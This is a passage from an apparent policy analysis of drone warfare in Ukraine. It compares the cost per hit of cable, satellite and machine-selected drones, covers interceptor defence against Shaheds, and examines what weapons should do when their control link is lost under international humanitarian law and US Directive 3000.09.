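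Ukrainian buyers also compete with Russia for optical fibre. Ukraine makes none, and its drones put Russia's only factory out of action in 2025, so both sides now rely heavily on China. Russian buyers seem better placed. *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long* (Safronov, 2026) reports that a Chinese manufacturer is selling spools of up to 100 kilometres on the Russian market. *Стало известно, что осложнит выпуск дронов на Украине* (Николаев, 2026), the Russian state outlet Vesti's account of the same Financial Times report, describes Ukrainian purchasing as split among hundreds of companies and middlemen. It puts drone makers' demand at up to 146 million kilometres by the end of 2026, 155 percent more than a year earlier.

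Dimko Zhluktenko, a soldier in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, wrote in May that the price of a 50-kilometre spool had risen from $300 to "easily" $2,500, and that soldiers were using cable less than before. His account and the delivery figures may both be right, though they seem to conflict. He was pricing the longest spools, which are affected most when fibre gets more expensive. And many of the drones delivered by April came under contracts signed at the old prices, which manufacturers were fulfilling at a loss. The ministry began adjusting contract prices for the cost of fibre only in late March. The deliveries therefore show that Ukraine wanted cable drones, but are weak evidence of how many it can afford at $30 a kilometre.

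### Satellite links

A drone with a satellite terminal can fly far beyond the reach of any cable, and its pilot can sit almost anywhere. Farrell describes crews in southern Ukraine who use a catapult to launch attack drones the size of a small car. Pilots in control rooms elsewhere in the country then take over through satellite internet. The drones attack targets about 35 to 300 kilometres behind the front. One widely used model, the American-built Hornet, costs around $5,000, including a terminal for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. It has hit many fuel transporters and supply trucks.

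Satellite control lets a person choose the target while working away from the Russian teams that hunt operators. The launch crews remain exposed, but they don't need to be skilled pilots.

For longer flights, the terminal is now cheaper than fibre. Oleksiy Babenko, a Ukrainian drone manufacturer, told Militarnyi that a terminal costs about 18,000 hryvnias, while the fibre alone for a 35-kilometre spool costs $700. At his exchange rate, the terminal costs about $420, the price of 21 kilometres of fibre at $20 per kilometre or 14 kilometres at $30.

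The weakness of a satellite link is that the company that owns it can cut off the user. In February 2026 Starlink disabled thousands of smuggled and stolen terminals that Russian forces were using, some of them to control attack drones, and Russia had to find another method quickly. Ukraine's access to Starlink also depends on the company's consent.

Sources disagree on whether Russia can jam Starlink. Roy Gardiner, an analyst at the research group Defense Tech for Ukraine, told 404 Media that doing so is impractical. A Russian war correspondent claims that new devices, each covering about 20 square kilometres, have cut Ukrainian drones off from Starlink along one highway. The claim, reported in Russia's government newspaper (Российская газета, *Командир РФ Варяг рассказал о дронах ВСУ "Баба-яга" на оптоволокне*, 2026), deserves caution. Even if it is true, devices that cover so little ground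 would protect selected roads rather than whole regions.

### The price of a connected hit

Sourced prices for fibre and terminals make it possible to extend the worked example. As before, the drone costs $500 and the operator $200. Twenty kilometres of fibre at $20 adds $400. The assumed hit rate is 0.45, slightly below the 0.50 for terminal guidance with a good link, to allow for the spool's weight and for broken cables. A hit then costs

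(900 + 200) / 0.45 = about $2,440

| Arrangement | Cost of a sortie | Hit rate | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio and terminal guidance, link jammed before the choice | $800 | 0.10 | $8,000 |
| 20 km cable at $5 per km (2025 price) | $800 | 0.45 | $1,780 |
| 20 km cable at $20 per km | $1,100 | 0.45 | $2,440 |
| 20 km cable at $30 per km | $1,300 | 0.45 | $2,890 |
| Satellite terminal | $1,120 | 0.45 | $2,490 |
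| Machine selection | $820 | 0.45 | $1,820 |

The satellite row assumes that the same small drone could carry a terminal, and leaves out the subscription.

When fibre-optic cable costs $20 per kilometre, having a person choose the target through a cable link costs about a third more than having a machine choose it. The two options cost the same at $6 per kilometre, and at the 2025 price human choice was slightly cheaper. The rise in fibre prices alone accounts for the change.

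The result is almost as sensitive to the hit rate. With fibre at $20, cable costs the same as machine selection if it hits 60 percent of the time. Jajcay's team hit with about 68 percent of the drones that kept their link. If cable crews did as well and their cables held in nine flights out of ten, they would hit about 61 percent of the time and human choice would again cost slightly less, though a heavier drone may do worse.

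At $2,440 per hit, cable also exceeds the example army's invented ceiling of $2,000. But where jamming is weak or starts late, the army can use radio with terminal guidance, at $1,600 per hit. If commanders know which sectors need cable, nearly half of all hits can come from cable drones without the average exceeding $2,000. An assessor who prices only the most heavily jammed sector will overstate what human control costs the whole army.

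Removing the operator saves little on long-range drones. Suppose a sortie uses a $5,000 drone and $200 of operator time, and software would cut the operator time to $20. The sortie's cost falls by only 3.5 percent, so an operator who raises the hit rate by 4 percent is worth keeping. If the longer flight raises the cost of operator time to $1,000, and software still cuts it by 90 percent, the operator has to raise the hit rate by about 18 percent to be worth keeping.

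### Where terminal guidance becomes target selection

Terminal guidance is cheap, at $50 to $100 a drone, but it needs a working link until the operator has marked a target. The head of a Ukrainian drone company, cited by ISW, said in 2024 that Russia placed its jammers along the front line rather than near the targets, which made it hard to keep contact with drones after launch. Another manufacturer said in May 2025 that FPV cameras could not recognise a target 500 metres away, half the distance CSIS gives as typical. Guidance did little for drones that lost their link before getting that close. It works well as a supplement to another method. For instance, the Hornet's satellite link can drop during a steep dive, and its software then finishes the attack, as Zhluktenko explained in an account relayed by 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026).

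In that case the operator has chosen the target but cannot call off the attack in its last seconds. The video may also stop before impact, so finding out what was hit requires another drone.

The software follows the target by storing its image and looking for that image in each new frame. As long as the target stays in view, a person's choice decides what the drone hits. But if a marked truck passes behind trees and a truck comes out the other side, the software has to determine whether it is the same truck before it can continue tracking.

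The longer the target was out of sight, the more of a choice the software makes when it finds a match. A truck at 40 kilometres an hour can travel 33 metres in three seconds and 333 metres in 30. The area it could have reached grows with the square of the distance, so after 30 seconds the software has a hundred times as much ground to search. Only one vehicle is likely to fit the description after three seconds on a quiet road, but several may fit after 30 seconds near a town, and software that then attacks the best match has selected a target from a category.

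The same thing can happen without any interruption when similar objects are close together. If the lock slides from one truck in a convoy to the next, the operator may have approved of attacking either, but if it slides from an army truck to a civilian one, nobody chose the target. ISW describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and struck a pile of debris. That error was harmless, but it shows that a weapon can strike something nobody chose even after a person has marked a target.

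An assessor should therefore ask how long the software may search for a lost target, how far from the last sighting it may search, and how closely a new object must match the old one. Re-acquiring a target carries out the operator's decision only if these limits are tight. Otherwise the system is selecting the target itself, even if its maker describes the feature differently.

Soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade say the software on their Bumblebee drones can pick out a particular target from a database and steer the drone into it, with or without a pilot, according to the introduction to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026), an interview about drone autonomy.

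### Has the AI revolution arrived?

In June 2025 ISW concluded that neither side was using AI drones at scale and that promises of an immediate revolution were premature. One developer called the guidance on short-range drones "raw". ISW did report Russian trials of a drone that reportedly selected its own targets and needed no operator to authorise the strike. Russia was launching 30 to 50 of these a day, far fewer than the 10,000 FPVs a day it was launching by September 2026.

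By late 2026, that finding was out of date on guidance. Zhluktenko said in August that a considerable share of modern Ukrainian drones could lock onto a target. Even the National Guard, which relies heavily on cable, is due to receive two drone models with AI navigation, according to РБК-Україна's *Нацгвардія отримає дві моделі дронів з навігацією на основі ШІ* (2026).

Machines have begun choosing targets in combat, not just in trials, but the evidence does not show that this has become normal. LB.ua reports that, according to an analysis of the wreckage, a Russian drone that struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July had chosen its own target. But Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, found in June that people were still flying drones by hand towards the target, while neural networks recognised objects and steered the last stretch. Zhluktenko also said that Ukrainian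 drones were not yet fully autonomous and that operators made the final choice of target.

Gardiner expects the shift toward autonomy to speed up as cable drones become scarcer. That is plausible, since both armies adopted cable partly because the software was poor, and now the software is better and the cable costs several times as much. But the National Guard's figures through September are evidence against this, since 70 percent of its drones used cable months after the price of fibre had soared.

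## Assess air defence separately

A commander who is unsure about a ground target can usually wait or send another drone later, but an air-defence crew cannot wait, because the enemy decides when the drones arrive and any drone that gets past will hit something. This makes defence against massed drone attacks the strongest case for reducing human involvement.

The main weapon in these attacks is the Shahed, an Iranian-designed propeller drone that flies hundreds of kilometres and explodes on impact. Russia builds its own version, the Geran. In May, Ukrainska Pravda's *The jet threat* (2026) reported an attack by 1,560 drones in 36 hours, an average of about seven every ten minutes across the whole country. That rate would be manageable if the drones came evenly, but an attacker can send many of them at one city in the same few minutes and overwhelm a defence that has only enough crews for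 the average.

A Shahed drone has nobody aboard and cannot surrender, so the objection that a machine should not decide to kill a person has much less force. Software can also identify targets more easily in the sky than in a street, because there are fewer objects to confuse. And hesitation gets civilians killed. Civilian deaths in Ukraine were 95 percent higher in October 2026 than in October 2025, according to UN figures cited by Fenbert (2026) in *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones*.

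All of this assumes that the object really is an uncrewed drone, and that its wreckage lands somewhere harmless.

### What it costs to stop a Shahed

C4ISRNET (2026), a defence news site, puts the price of a missile at over $3 million for the American Patriot system and slightly over $1 million for NASAMS, a shorter-range system. It puts the cost of a Shahed as low as $35,000, while UNITED24 Media says one can cost upwards of $100,000. Both say interceptor drones cost $3,000 to $5,000, though Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* gives about $2,300 for the Sting, a common model.

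Ukraine's then commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said that interceptor drones flew about 6,300 sorties in February 2026 and destroyed more than 1,500 Russian drones, or about one for every 4.2 sorties. The table uses that rate for interceptor drones and assumes that every missile hits, which favours the missiles.

| Weapon | Spent per drone destroyed | Cost-exchange ratio, $35,000 Shahed | Ratio, $100,000 Shahed |
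|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot missile | $3 million | 86 | 30 |
| NASAMS missile | $1 million | 29 | 10 |
| Interceptor drone at $5,000 | $21,000 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Interceptor drone at $3,000 | $12,600 | 0.36 | 0.13 |

C4ISRNET reports that about a third of the drones in mass attacks are foam-and-plywood decoys. If a third of the interceptors' kills were decoys, the cost of destroying a real Shahed would rise by half, to between $18,900 and $31,500. That is still less than the cheapest Shahed costs, though the figures exclude crews and radar.

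Heavy machine-gun ammunition costs a few dollars a round, so a 200-round burst costs less than most interceptor drones. The larger expense is covering a city, which takes many guns because each reaches only a kilometre or two, and every gun needs a crew or an automated mount.

A missile that costs 29 times as much as the drone it destroys can still be worth firing. If the drone would otherwise do $5 million of damage to a power station and nothing cheaper can stop it, a $1 million missile is a good buy. But missiles run out, and a Patriot fired at a Shahed is no longer available to intercept ballistic and hypersonic missiles, for which there is no alternative. Ukraine intercepted only 26 of these from September to November, about 8 percent of those Russia fired, according to NV's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026).

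The war with Iran exposed the same weakness in better-funded armies. Livingstone (2026), in *These are Ukraine's $1,000 interceptor drones the Pentagon wants to buy*, reports that Iran fired nearly 2,000 drones and over 500 ballistic missiles in the first week, and that the defenders used more than 800 Patriot missiles in three days. At $3 million each, those missiles cost $2.4 billion, while 2,000 Shaheds at the lowest price would cost $70 million. Many of the Patriots were presumably aimed at ballistic missiles, so the two sums do not form a cost-exchange ratio. President Zelensky said 800 was more than Ukraine had received in four years, which is hard to reconcile with Just Security's report that Ukraine fired about 700 in a single winter. Within days the Pentagon and at least one Gulf state were in talks to buy Ukrainian interceptor drones.

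### What the success rates count

Ukrainian reports from 2026 credit interceptor drones with nearly 30 percent of aerial kills and success rates of up to 95 percent. The first figure comes from Colonel Yurii Cherevashenko, who commands the air force's unmanned air defences and said in February that interceptors accounted for 30 percent of the aerial targets destroyed (Romanenko, 2026, *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones*). Syrskyi put their share of Shahed kills over Kyiv that month at more than 70 percent. The 30 and 70 percent figures are shares of the drones shot down, not of those launched.

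The 95 percent figure is much weaker. It appears in a UNITED24 Media photo caption, which attributes it to interceptors "with AI assistance" without explaining it. Two similar figures measure other things. The Kyiv Independent reports that Ukraine's defences as a whole stopped about 95 percent of drones at their peak in May, and the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Next-generation interceptors* describes a system that automates 95 percent of the steps in an interception.

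More careful claims are lower. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) gives a mission success rate above 60 percent, and Zelensky has said 68 percent, but Syrskyi's February figures work out to 24 percent. The most likely explanation is that the higher rates leave out flights that never got close to a target. The lower rate is safer for estimating costs, though it overstates them if some interceptors are reused.

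Even the number of kills varies by source. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones* reports a claim by Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, that interceptors destroyed more than 33,000 drones in March, roughly double the February total. That implies about 16,500 in February, eleven times Syrskyi's figure. Fedorov probably included small drones over the front line. Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no 'antidote' to Russia's new jet-powered drones* (2026) cautions that Ukrainian agencies have a stake in what they report, although videos and wreckage support the general picture.

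### Sixty drones in ten minutes

Suppose 60 drones reach a city's defences within ten minutes. Ten crews fly one interceptor each, an engagement takes five minutes, and 70 percent of engagements succeed. Each crew has time for two, so the crews make 20 attempts and destroy 14 drones. The other 46 get through. In general:

drones destroyed = success rate × the smaller of (drones arriving, crews × interceptors per crew × time available / time per engagement)

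Now suppose software flies the interceptors and each crew supervises four at once. The crews can make 80 attempts, enough to engage all 60 drones once and destroy 42. Eighteen get through, or about ten if the crews can use their spare attempts on the surviving drones.

The cost-exchange ratio does not reflect this improvement. With $3,000 interceptors and $35,000 Shaheds, the defenders spend $60,000 to destroy $490,000 worth of drones in the first case and $180,000 to destroy $1.47 million worth in the second. The ratio is 0.12 in both cases, even though 28 fewer drones hit the city in the second.

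Accuracy also matters less in air defence than in ground attack. In the earlier ground-attack example, a small loss of accuracy made machine selection the worse choice. The automated interceptors in the air defence example could succeed only a quarter of the time and still destroy more drones than crews flying by hand. Hughes's salvo equations lead to the same conclusion, since an operator limit reduces the number of incoming weapons a defender can stop.

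None of this requires software to choose the targets. If the software does all the flying, ten people have 100 seconds for each of the 60 drones, which is plenty of time to look at a radar track and decide. The time falls to ten seconds only if all 60 arrive within a minute.

The drones may not arrive so close together. Rozouvan's *Still significant limits on UAV swarms* quotes Colonel Ivan Pavlenko, the Ukrainian military's head of electronic and cyber warfare, as saying that Russia launches hundreds of drones at once but they spread out over a 200-kilometre flight, which "gives us time to react". If the 60 drones arrive over half an hour instead of ten minutes, ten crews flying by hand can engage every one and destroy the same 42.

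Thirty crews could also do it in ten minutes. Remote piloting could bring in the extra pilots from quieter regions, as with attack drones, if the link holds. A Ukrainian training centre has intercepted a Shahed using an interceptor whose pilot was far from its launch site, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's Litavr just intercepted Shahed in way nobody had before*.

### Jet drones leave less time

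Russia responded to cheap interceptors with faster drones. A propeller-driven Shahed flies at about 185 kilometres per hour, whereas the jet-powered Geran-4 and Geran-5 reach 500 and 600. A 200-kilometre flight takes a Shahed 65 minutes and a Geran-5 20. *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* (Katola, 2026) reports that the time to react can fall from about a minute to as little as six seconds for gun crews waiting in trucks along the route. Six seconds is only one second more than the minimum ARI proposed for any human approval.

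*A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) shows that the gap between drones launched and drones shot down widened from June, as jet drones arrived. In September Ukraine stopped about 55 percent of 2,730 jet drones. By 6 December the new commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, put the rate at 80 percent or more, compared with 95 to 100 percent for ordinary Shaheds. *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that 255 jet drones and roughly 70 other drones were not shot down in one week in late November.

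Colonel Oleksandr Saienko, a former brigade commander, told Euromaidan Press that operators will have less and less time "until automation becomes a requirement". He is probably right about the last seconds of an interception. But much of the recovery since September has depended on people. Drapatyi said that F-16 pilots shoot down 40 percent of the jet drones. This is hard to sustain because Ukraine is short of air-to-air missiles. Stopping one jet drone costs between $2,000 and $4 million, depending on the weapon (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save $25,000*). Russia also pays more, because the jet drones cost several times as much to build as the old model, according to estimates reported by Meduza.

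Some of the delay in air defence came from waiting for approval rather than from human judgment. sUAS News' *How Ukraine Hacked Air Defense* (2026) reports that crews once waited for a distant headquarters to approve each shot. When local crews got their own drone video and the authority to fire, reaction times fell from minutes to seconds. The article links to a company in the business, so its favourable account needs some discounting, but moving a decision closer to the front is an alternative to handing it to software. Earlier detection is another. A National Guard drone commander who goes by Phoenix told Military Times, in the article that C4ISRNET also carried, that "we just need better radar". Spotting a 600-kilometre-per-hour drone 50 kilometres further out gives the crew five more minutes.

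### Many interceptors, one person

Most interceptor pilots still fly by hand. Phoenix said AI features sometimes "just aren't working", and an engineer quoted by CEPA, a Washington research institute, described most interceptors as manually flown. The manufacturer SkyFall counted dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Shahed-type drones between November 2025 and June 2026, among thousands of interceptions, according to DroneXL (2026). Lange (2026), a commentator who tests such systems, says interceptors bring down few or no targets at most demonstrations. Lange gives no figures, but the claim is consistent with the number of pilots Ukraine still employs.

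A person still chooses the target in the more automated systems. The Ukrainian firm MaXon built the system that automates 95 percent of the steps. Its operator picks a drone on a screen and orders the attack, and the software then flies the interceptor there, recognises the Shahed and locks on. UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian AI Interceptors Are Now Downing Russian Shahed Drones Autonomously* reports that the operator can cancel the attack at any moment and that the system has passed combat trials in the Kharkiv region.

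Developers now want each operator to oversee more interceptors. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Developing AI-Driven Drone Swarms to Counter Russian Shaheds* describes one operator controlling several at once as the most realistic near-term step. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, is going further with a battery of 64 autonomous interceptors that needs a person only at the last step, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026). Ukraine's Defence Ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify the target in the final stage of an interception.

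Whether human approval amounts to control depends on how many people are checking targets and how quickly the targets arrive. One person who has to verify 64 targets in ten minutes has about nine seconds for each. If the targets arrive within two minutes, that person has less than two seconds for each, and approval becomes a formality. Four people dividing the targets equally would have about 38 seconds per target in the first case and 7.5 in the second.

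The final stage is also an awkward time to ask a person for a decision, because the interceptor's camera finally has a clear picture of the target but there is hardly any time to look at it. Choosing from radar tracks gives a person minutes, but with less detail. MaXon's arrangement combines the two by having a person choose early and letting them cancel late. A 64-drone battery working this way would spread the choices over the whole approach and use the last seconds only to stop mistakes.

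### Friendly and civilian aircraft

Automated air defence systems have made the worst mistake in air defence, which is to shoot down an aircraft with people inside. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The software had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars. A British board of inquiry found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide, received no identification signal from the jet and lacked communications equipment that would have given them a fuller picture of the airspace. Ten days later, a Patriot battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot.

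In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the Iraq campaign. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, while Iraq made nine ballistic missile attacks. Under those conditions even a very reliable system is dangerous. If it wrongly engaged one friendly flight in 10,000, it would shoot down about four aircraft. The board described Patriot's operation as largely automatic and recommended giving operators more control.

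Over Ukraine, by contrast, most of the objects in the sky during a raid are hostile, so an automatic system has fewer chances to make a fatal error for each drone it stops. Ukrainian defences intercepted more than 7,100 Shahed-type drones and decoys in October, including 2,688 jet-powered ones (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October*, 2026). But the F-16s that hunt jet drones fly among their targets. Speed alone is not enough to tell friendly aircraft from drones, because a fighter can slow to the speed of a jet drone, and a helicopter or light aircraft flies about as fast as a propeller-driven Shahed.

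Ukraine closed its airspace to airliners in February 2022, which removed the most serious risk, that of shooting one down. A country that wants to keep its airports open cannot copy Ukraine's arrangements without accounting for that risk. In January 2020 an Iranian air-defence crew mistook a Ukrainian airliner for a cruise missile and shot it down, killing all 176 people aboard. An Iranian commander said the operator had ten seconds to decide.

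In the saturation example, having each crew supervise four interceptors stops 28 more drones per raid. If each drone that gets through kills 0.1 people on average (an invented figure), the change saves 2.8 lives per raid. Mistakenly shooting down one airliner with 176 people aboard would then kill as many people as the change saves in about 63 raids.

Human operators decided to fire in the Tornado and airliner cases, so a person's presence is not enough to prevent mistaken attacks. Both crews had little time and poor information. For oversight to work, an operator needs a current picture of friendly and civilian flights, a working way to identify them and the authority to hold fire. Commanders can also prohibit automatic engagement in the corridors that friendly aircraft use.

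### Wreckage over cities

Drones that defenders shoot down often fall with their warheads intact. By October, Ukraine had placed at least 12 heavy machine-gun turrets in Kyiv and planned eight more in the surrounding region, according to NV's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026). The turrets use machine vision to aim at jet drones in the last part of their flight, close to the power stations and bridges that the turrets protect. Air force reserve officer Anatoliy Khrapchynskyi told NV that a falling warhead can explode at window height and cause severe civilian casualties.

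An operator can sometimes choose where a drone's wreckage falls by delaying the shot. A propeller-driven Shahed flies about 500 metres in ten seconds, which may take it from an apartment block to a park. A jet drone flies nearly 1.7 kilometres in that time and may hit its target before the operator fires. Where there is no time for that judgment, people can make it in advance by marking the directions in which a turret must not fire. Intercepting drones before they reach the city is better still, and Ukraine places some of its faster interceptors forward for this purpose.

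### From drones to people

The whole case for quicker, more automatic defence depends on the target being uncrewed, but the weapons are not limited to such targets. The Alexa Spatium, a jet-powered interceptor that entered Ukrainian service in August, can also attack helicopters and ground targets, according to the Defence Ministry. Its software will not necessarily choose those targets, but an army could extend a permission written for "interceptors" to attacks on people without buying a new weapon.

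Kokhanovskyy, the engineer behind the 64-drone battery, has worked on both uses. He told New Scientist that, two years earlier, ten quadcopters with no connection to an operator had flown towards Russian positions near Bakhmut, programmed to attack whatever they found. He said that people later sent drones to inspect the area and found that the quadcopters had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck. His account is the only evidence for the attack. He wants Ukraine to change the rule that requires a person at the final stage.

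There are some practical barriers to such a spread. SkyFall trained its guidance software on more than 10,000 videos of Shahed interceptions, and a program that has learned to find a Shahed against the sky cannot reliably find a soldier in a trench. But engineers can retrain software, and a turret's heavy machine gun is as lethal to people as to drones. Permission for automatic defence should therefore depend on the type of target rather than the type of weapon, and cover only uncrewed aircraft in flight in a particular area. An inspector can check this by looking at what the software can recognise and what the unit has hit.

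## Decide what the weapon does when its link is lost

An operator can lose contact with a weapon because a cable snaps, a satellite company cuts off service, or a jammer reaches further than the crew expected. An army therefore has to decide in advance what each weapon will do when this happens. This fallback behaviour is set in the weapon's software, and under heavy jamming it can matter more than anything the operator does.

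### Six fallback behaviours

In order of decreasing human control, a weapon that loses its link can:

1. abort the attack and make its explosive charge safe
2. return to a place the crew has set
3. wait and try to reconnect
4. continue to the target a person has already chosen
5. search a bounded area for a type of target that a commander approved before launch
6. attack anything its software recognises as a target

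Aborting wastes the sortie. There is no strike for anyone to answer for, but the drone still comes down somewhere and may fall on someone. A charge that fails to disarm can kill whoever finds it. If the drone was supposed to stop an assault, the soldiers it was protecting may also die because it aborted.

Returning saves the drone but halves the distance at which it can attack. It must always keep enough battery to fly home, so a drone that can fly 20 kilometres in total can attack only up to 10 kilometres away. It also has to find its way back, possibly while jamming disrupts satellite navigation. If it succeeds, it brings explosives back to a crew that is trying to stay hidden, and an enemy drone may follow it.

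Waiting leaves the choice of target with the operator if the link comes back, which can happen quickly near a small jammer. But the operator may then approve a strike on a truck from memory of the frozen picture, although people have since gathered around it. Waiting also drains the battery, and the drone needs a second fallback for when the link stays down. That fallback is the most important setting, and a maker who says only that a drone "waits for its operator" has left it out.

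A weapon that continues to its chosen target after losing its link keeps nearly all its military value, which is why terminal guidance is so popular. A person has still chosen the target, but nobody can call off the strike if a soldier surrenders or a family walks up to the target vehicle. If a marked truck drives away, a weapon that follows the truck may still hit it, but one that flies to a point on a map will hit whatever has taken the truck's place. An old map adds to the danger because a building marked as a command post last month may now be a shelter.

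A weapon that searches for an approved type of target after losing its link still makes most of its hits. But the commander approved the strike in advance, without choosing the particular object to be hit. The software may mistake a farm lorry for an army one. Civilians may return to a village that was empty when the commander approved the search, or friendly troops may advance into an area marked as enemy ground on yesterday's map.

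If a weapon attacks anything it recognises, the only human decision left is whether to launch it. The ten quadcopters that Kokhanovskyy described near Bakhmut reportedly worked this way, and the Russian drone that hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia may have had this setting or a narrower one. Jamming the link does not stop such a weapon, but the weapon can mistakenly attack wrecks, decoys or its own side's vehicles.

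A weapon can be set to respond to a lost link differently before and after a person marks a target. A drone that returns if the link drops before that point, and continues if it drops afterward, strikes only targets that a person chose. The designer must also decide how long the signal has to be missing before the software treats the link as lost. A drone that switches to its fallback after half a second of frozen video will do so far more often than one that waits ten seconds.

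### How often the fallback decides

The fallback setting matters little if only 2 percent of sorties lose the link before anyone has chosen a target. If 60 percent do, the setting governs what the weapon does on most sorties, and operators choose the target on at most 40 percent.

The share of strikes that the fallback governs can be very different, because some settings produce no strikes. If q is the share of sorties that end in a strike when the link holds, and r is the share that do so under the fallback, then

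share of strikes governed by the fallback = j × r / (j × r + (1 − j) × q)

These rates include strikes on invalid targets. In the running example, half of sorties end in a strike whether a person or software chooses the target, although software picks an invalid target one time in ten. So if j is 60 percent and the weapon searches for a target when it loses its link, software chooses the target in 60 percent of strikes. If the weapon aborts instead, r is zero and a person has chosen the target in every strike.

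Two armies could thus fly the same drones under the same jamming, and both could truthfully say that a person approves every target while the link works, even if people chose all the targets in one army and only 40 percent in the other. A claim about human oversight means little unless it also states the fallback setting and how often the weapons use it.

There is little evidence on j. Jajcay's team lost the link on about 37 percent of its sorties. This is an upper limit on j for that team, because some of the pilots had probably already picked a target when the link dropped.

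Averages can also mislead, because jamming is usually heaviest where the fighting is. Suppose a brigade flies 800 sorties in quiet sectors, where 10 percent lose the link early, and 200 during an assault, where 80 percent do. The average loss rate is 24 percent, but with a search fallback, software would choose four out of five targets in the assault.

An army can document this part of oversight cheaply, in records that survive even if the drone is destroyed. The control station can record the fallback setting before take-off, the time it lost contact with the drone, and whether the operator had marked a target by then.

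### What the enemy gains by jamming

The fallback setting also affects how much the enemy gains by jamming. Suppose a jammer breaks the link to 100 drones before anyone has chosen a target, and each valid hit would cost the enemy $10,000. With working links, the drones would score 50 valid hits. If they abort instead, jamming saves the enemy $500,000. If they search for targets and score 45 valid hits, it saves only $50,000. A jammer that costs $100,000 to operate over that period would therefore pay for itself only if the drones abort.

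The threat of machine selection could therefore protect human choice, which is an argument for the permissive setting. If jamming gains the enemy almost nothing, the enemy may stop jamming. Links will then work, and people will choose nearly all the targets.

The argument is probably wrong for this war. A jammer crew usually cannot tell how an approaching drone is set, and the same jammer also stops ordinary radio drones, so the crew has good reason to leave it on. The enemy can also put out more decoys, which work better when no person checks the target. If decoys and other invalid targets took four in ten strikes instead of one in ten, the 100 drones would make only 30 valid hits. Jamming would then be worthwhile again, saving the enemy $200,000 before the cost of the decoys.

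Jamming is a complete defence against a weapon set to abort when it loses its link. That encourages the enemy to jam more, so an army that keeps this setting will have to rely more on cable and other links that are hard to jam.

If a drone can search for targets on its own, jamming its link shifts the targeting decision from a person to software, close to whatever the jammer is protecting. That may be a town full of the jammer's own civilians. In occupied territory, the civilians may be the attacker's own citizens. For example, a Ukrainian drone searching for trucks around an occupied Ukrainian town puts Ukrainians at risk. A commander who cares about those civilians has a reason not to jam near them, but a ruthless one may see propaganda value in a strike that goes wrong.

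The attacker remains responsible in either case. Under Additional Protocol I, one side's violations do not release the other from its duties towards civilians. The attacker also chose the setting knowing what jamming would trigger.

### The duty to cancel an attack

The protocol requires attackers to distinguish civilians from military targets and to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. If they are in doubt about whether a person is a civilian, they must treat that person as one. Software expresses doubt as a low confidence score, and someone has to decide how low the score must be before the weapon does not fire.

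Article 57 adds a duty that continues after launch. Attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, as a hospital does, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A separate article forbids attacks on people who have clearly shown that they want to surrender.

The difficulty is the phrase "becomes apparent", because once the link breaks, the operator can learn nothing new through the weapon's camera. On a narrow reading, the duty to cancel then requires nothing of the operator, just as it requires nothing of a gunner who has already fired a shell.

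That reading works for a drone seconds from a target a person has marked, but it is much weaker for one that searches for half an hour, because far more can change in that time. Article 57 also requires attackers to take all feasible precautions when choosing weapons and methods. If a commander expects the link to fail, the sensible reading is that they must compensate before launch for much of the lost ability to cancel, by setting tight limits on time, area and target type or by choosing another weapon.

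How quickly the human decision goes out of date depends on the place. Suppose civilian vehicles arrive at a target at random, two an hour on average. The chance that at least one arrives within t hours of the last human look is

1 − e^(−2t)

A drone that locks on from a kilometre away and flies at 100 kilometres an hour takes 36 seconds to arrive, and the chance that a civilian vehicle appears in that time is 2 percent. The chance rises to 28 percent over a ten-minute search and 86 percent over an hour. The weapon will not necessarily hit the vehicle, but the person who approved the attack did not know it would be there.

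On this reading, aborting, returning and waiting raise no difficulty under Article 57, though operators must reassess the attack after the weapon reconnects. Continuing to a chosen target is usually defensible if the remaining flight is short. Searching for a target is defensible only if the planners have good grounds to expect that everything that matches the approved type within a set area and time will be a lawful target. Attacking anything the weapon recognises, without limits on place or time, is very hard to reconcile with these duties because nobody has considered who might be nearby.

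Cost matters to the legal question because lawyers generally take "feasible" to mean practicable in the circumstances, including military ones. An army that has run out of cable drones can say that it had no practicable alternative, but its case is much weaker if it has them in store and wants to save a few hundred dollars per hit.

### The American rule on lost communications

In November 2012, Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defence, issued the first version of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). It required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to ensure that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", the weapon would not select and engage targets that an operator had not already selected.

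The rule allowed such a weapon to abort, return, wait or continue to a chosen target, but not to search for new targets. Autonomous weapons fell outside the rule and needed approval from senior officials instead.

The sentence is missing from the current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The deletion attracted little notice. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) compares the two versions and criticises other cuts, including a phrase about "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties".

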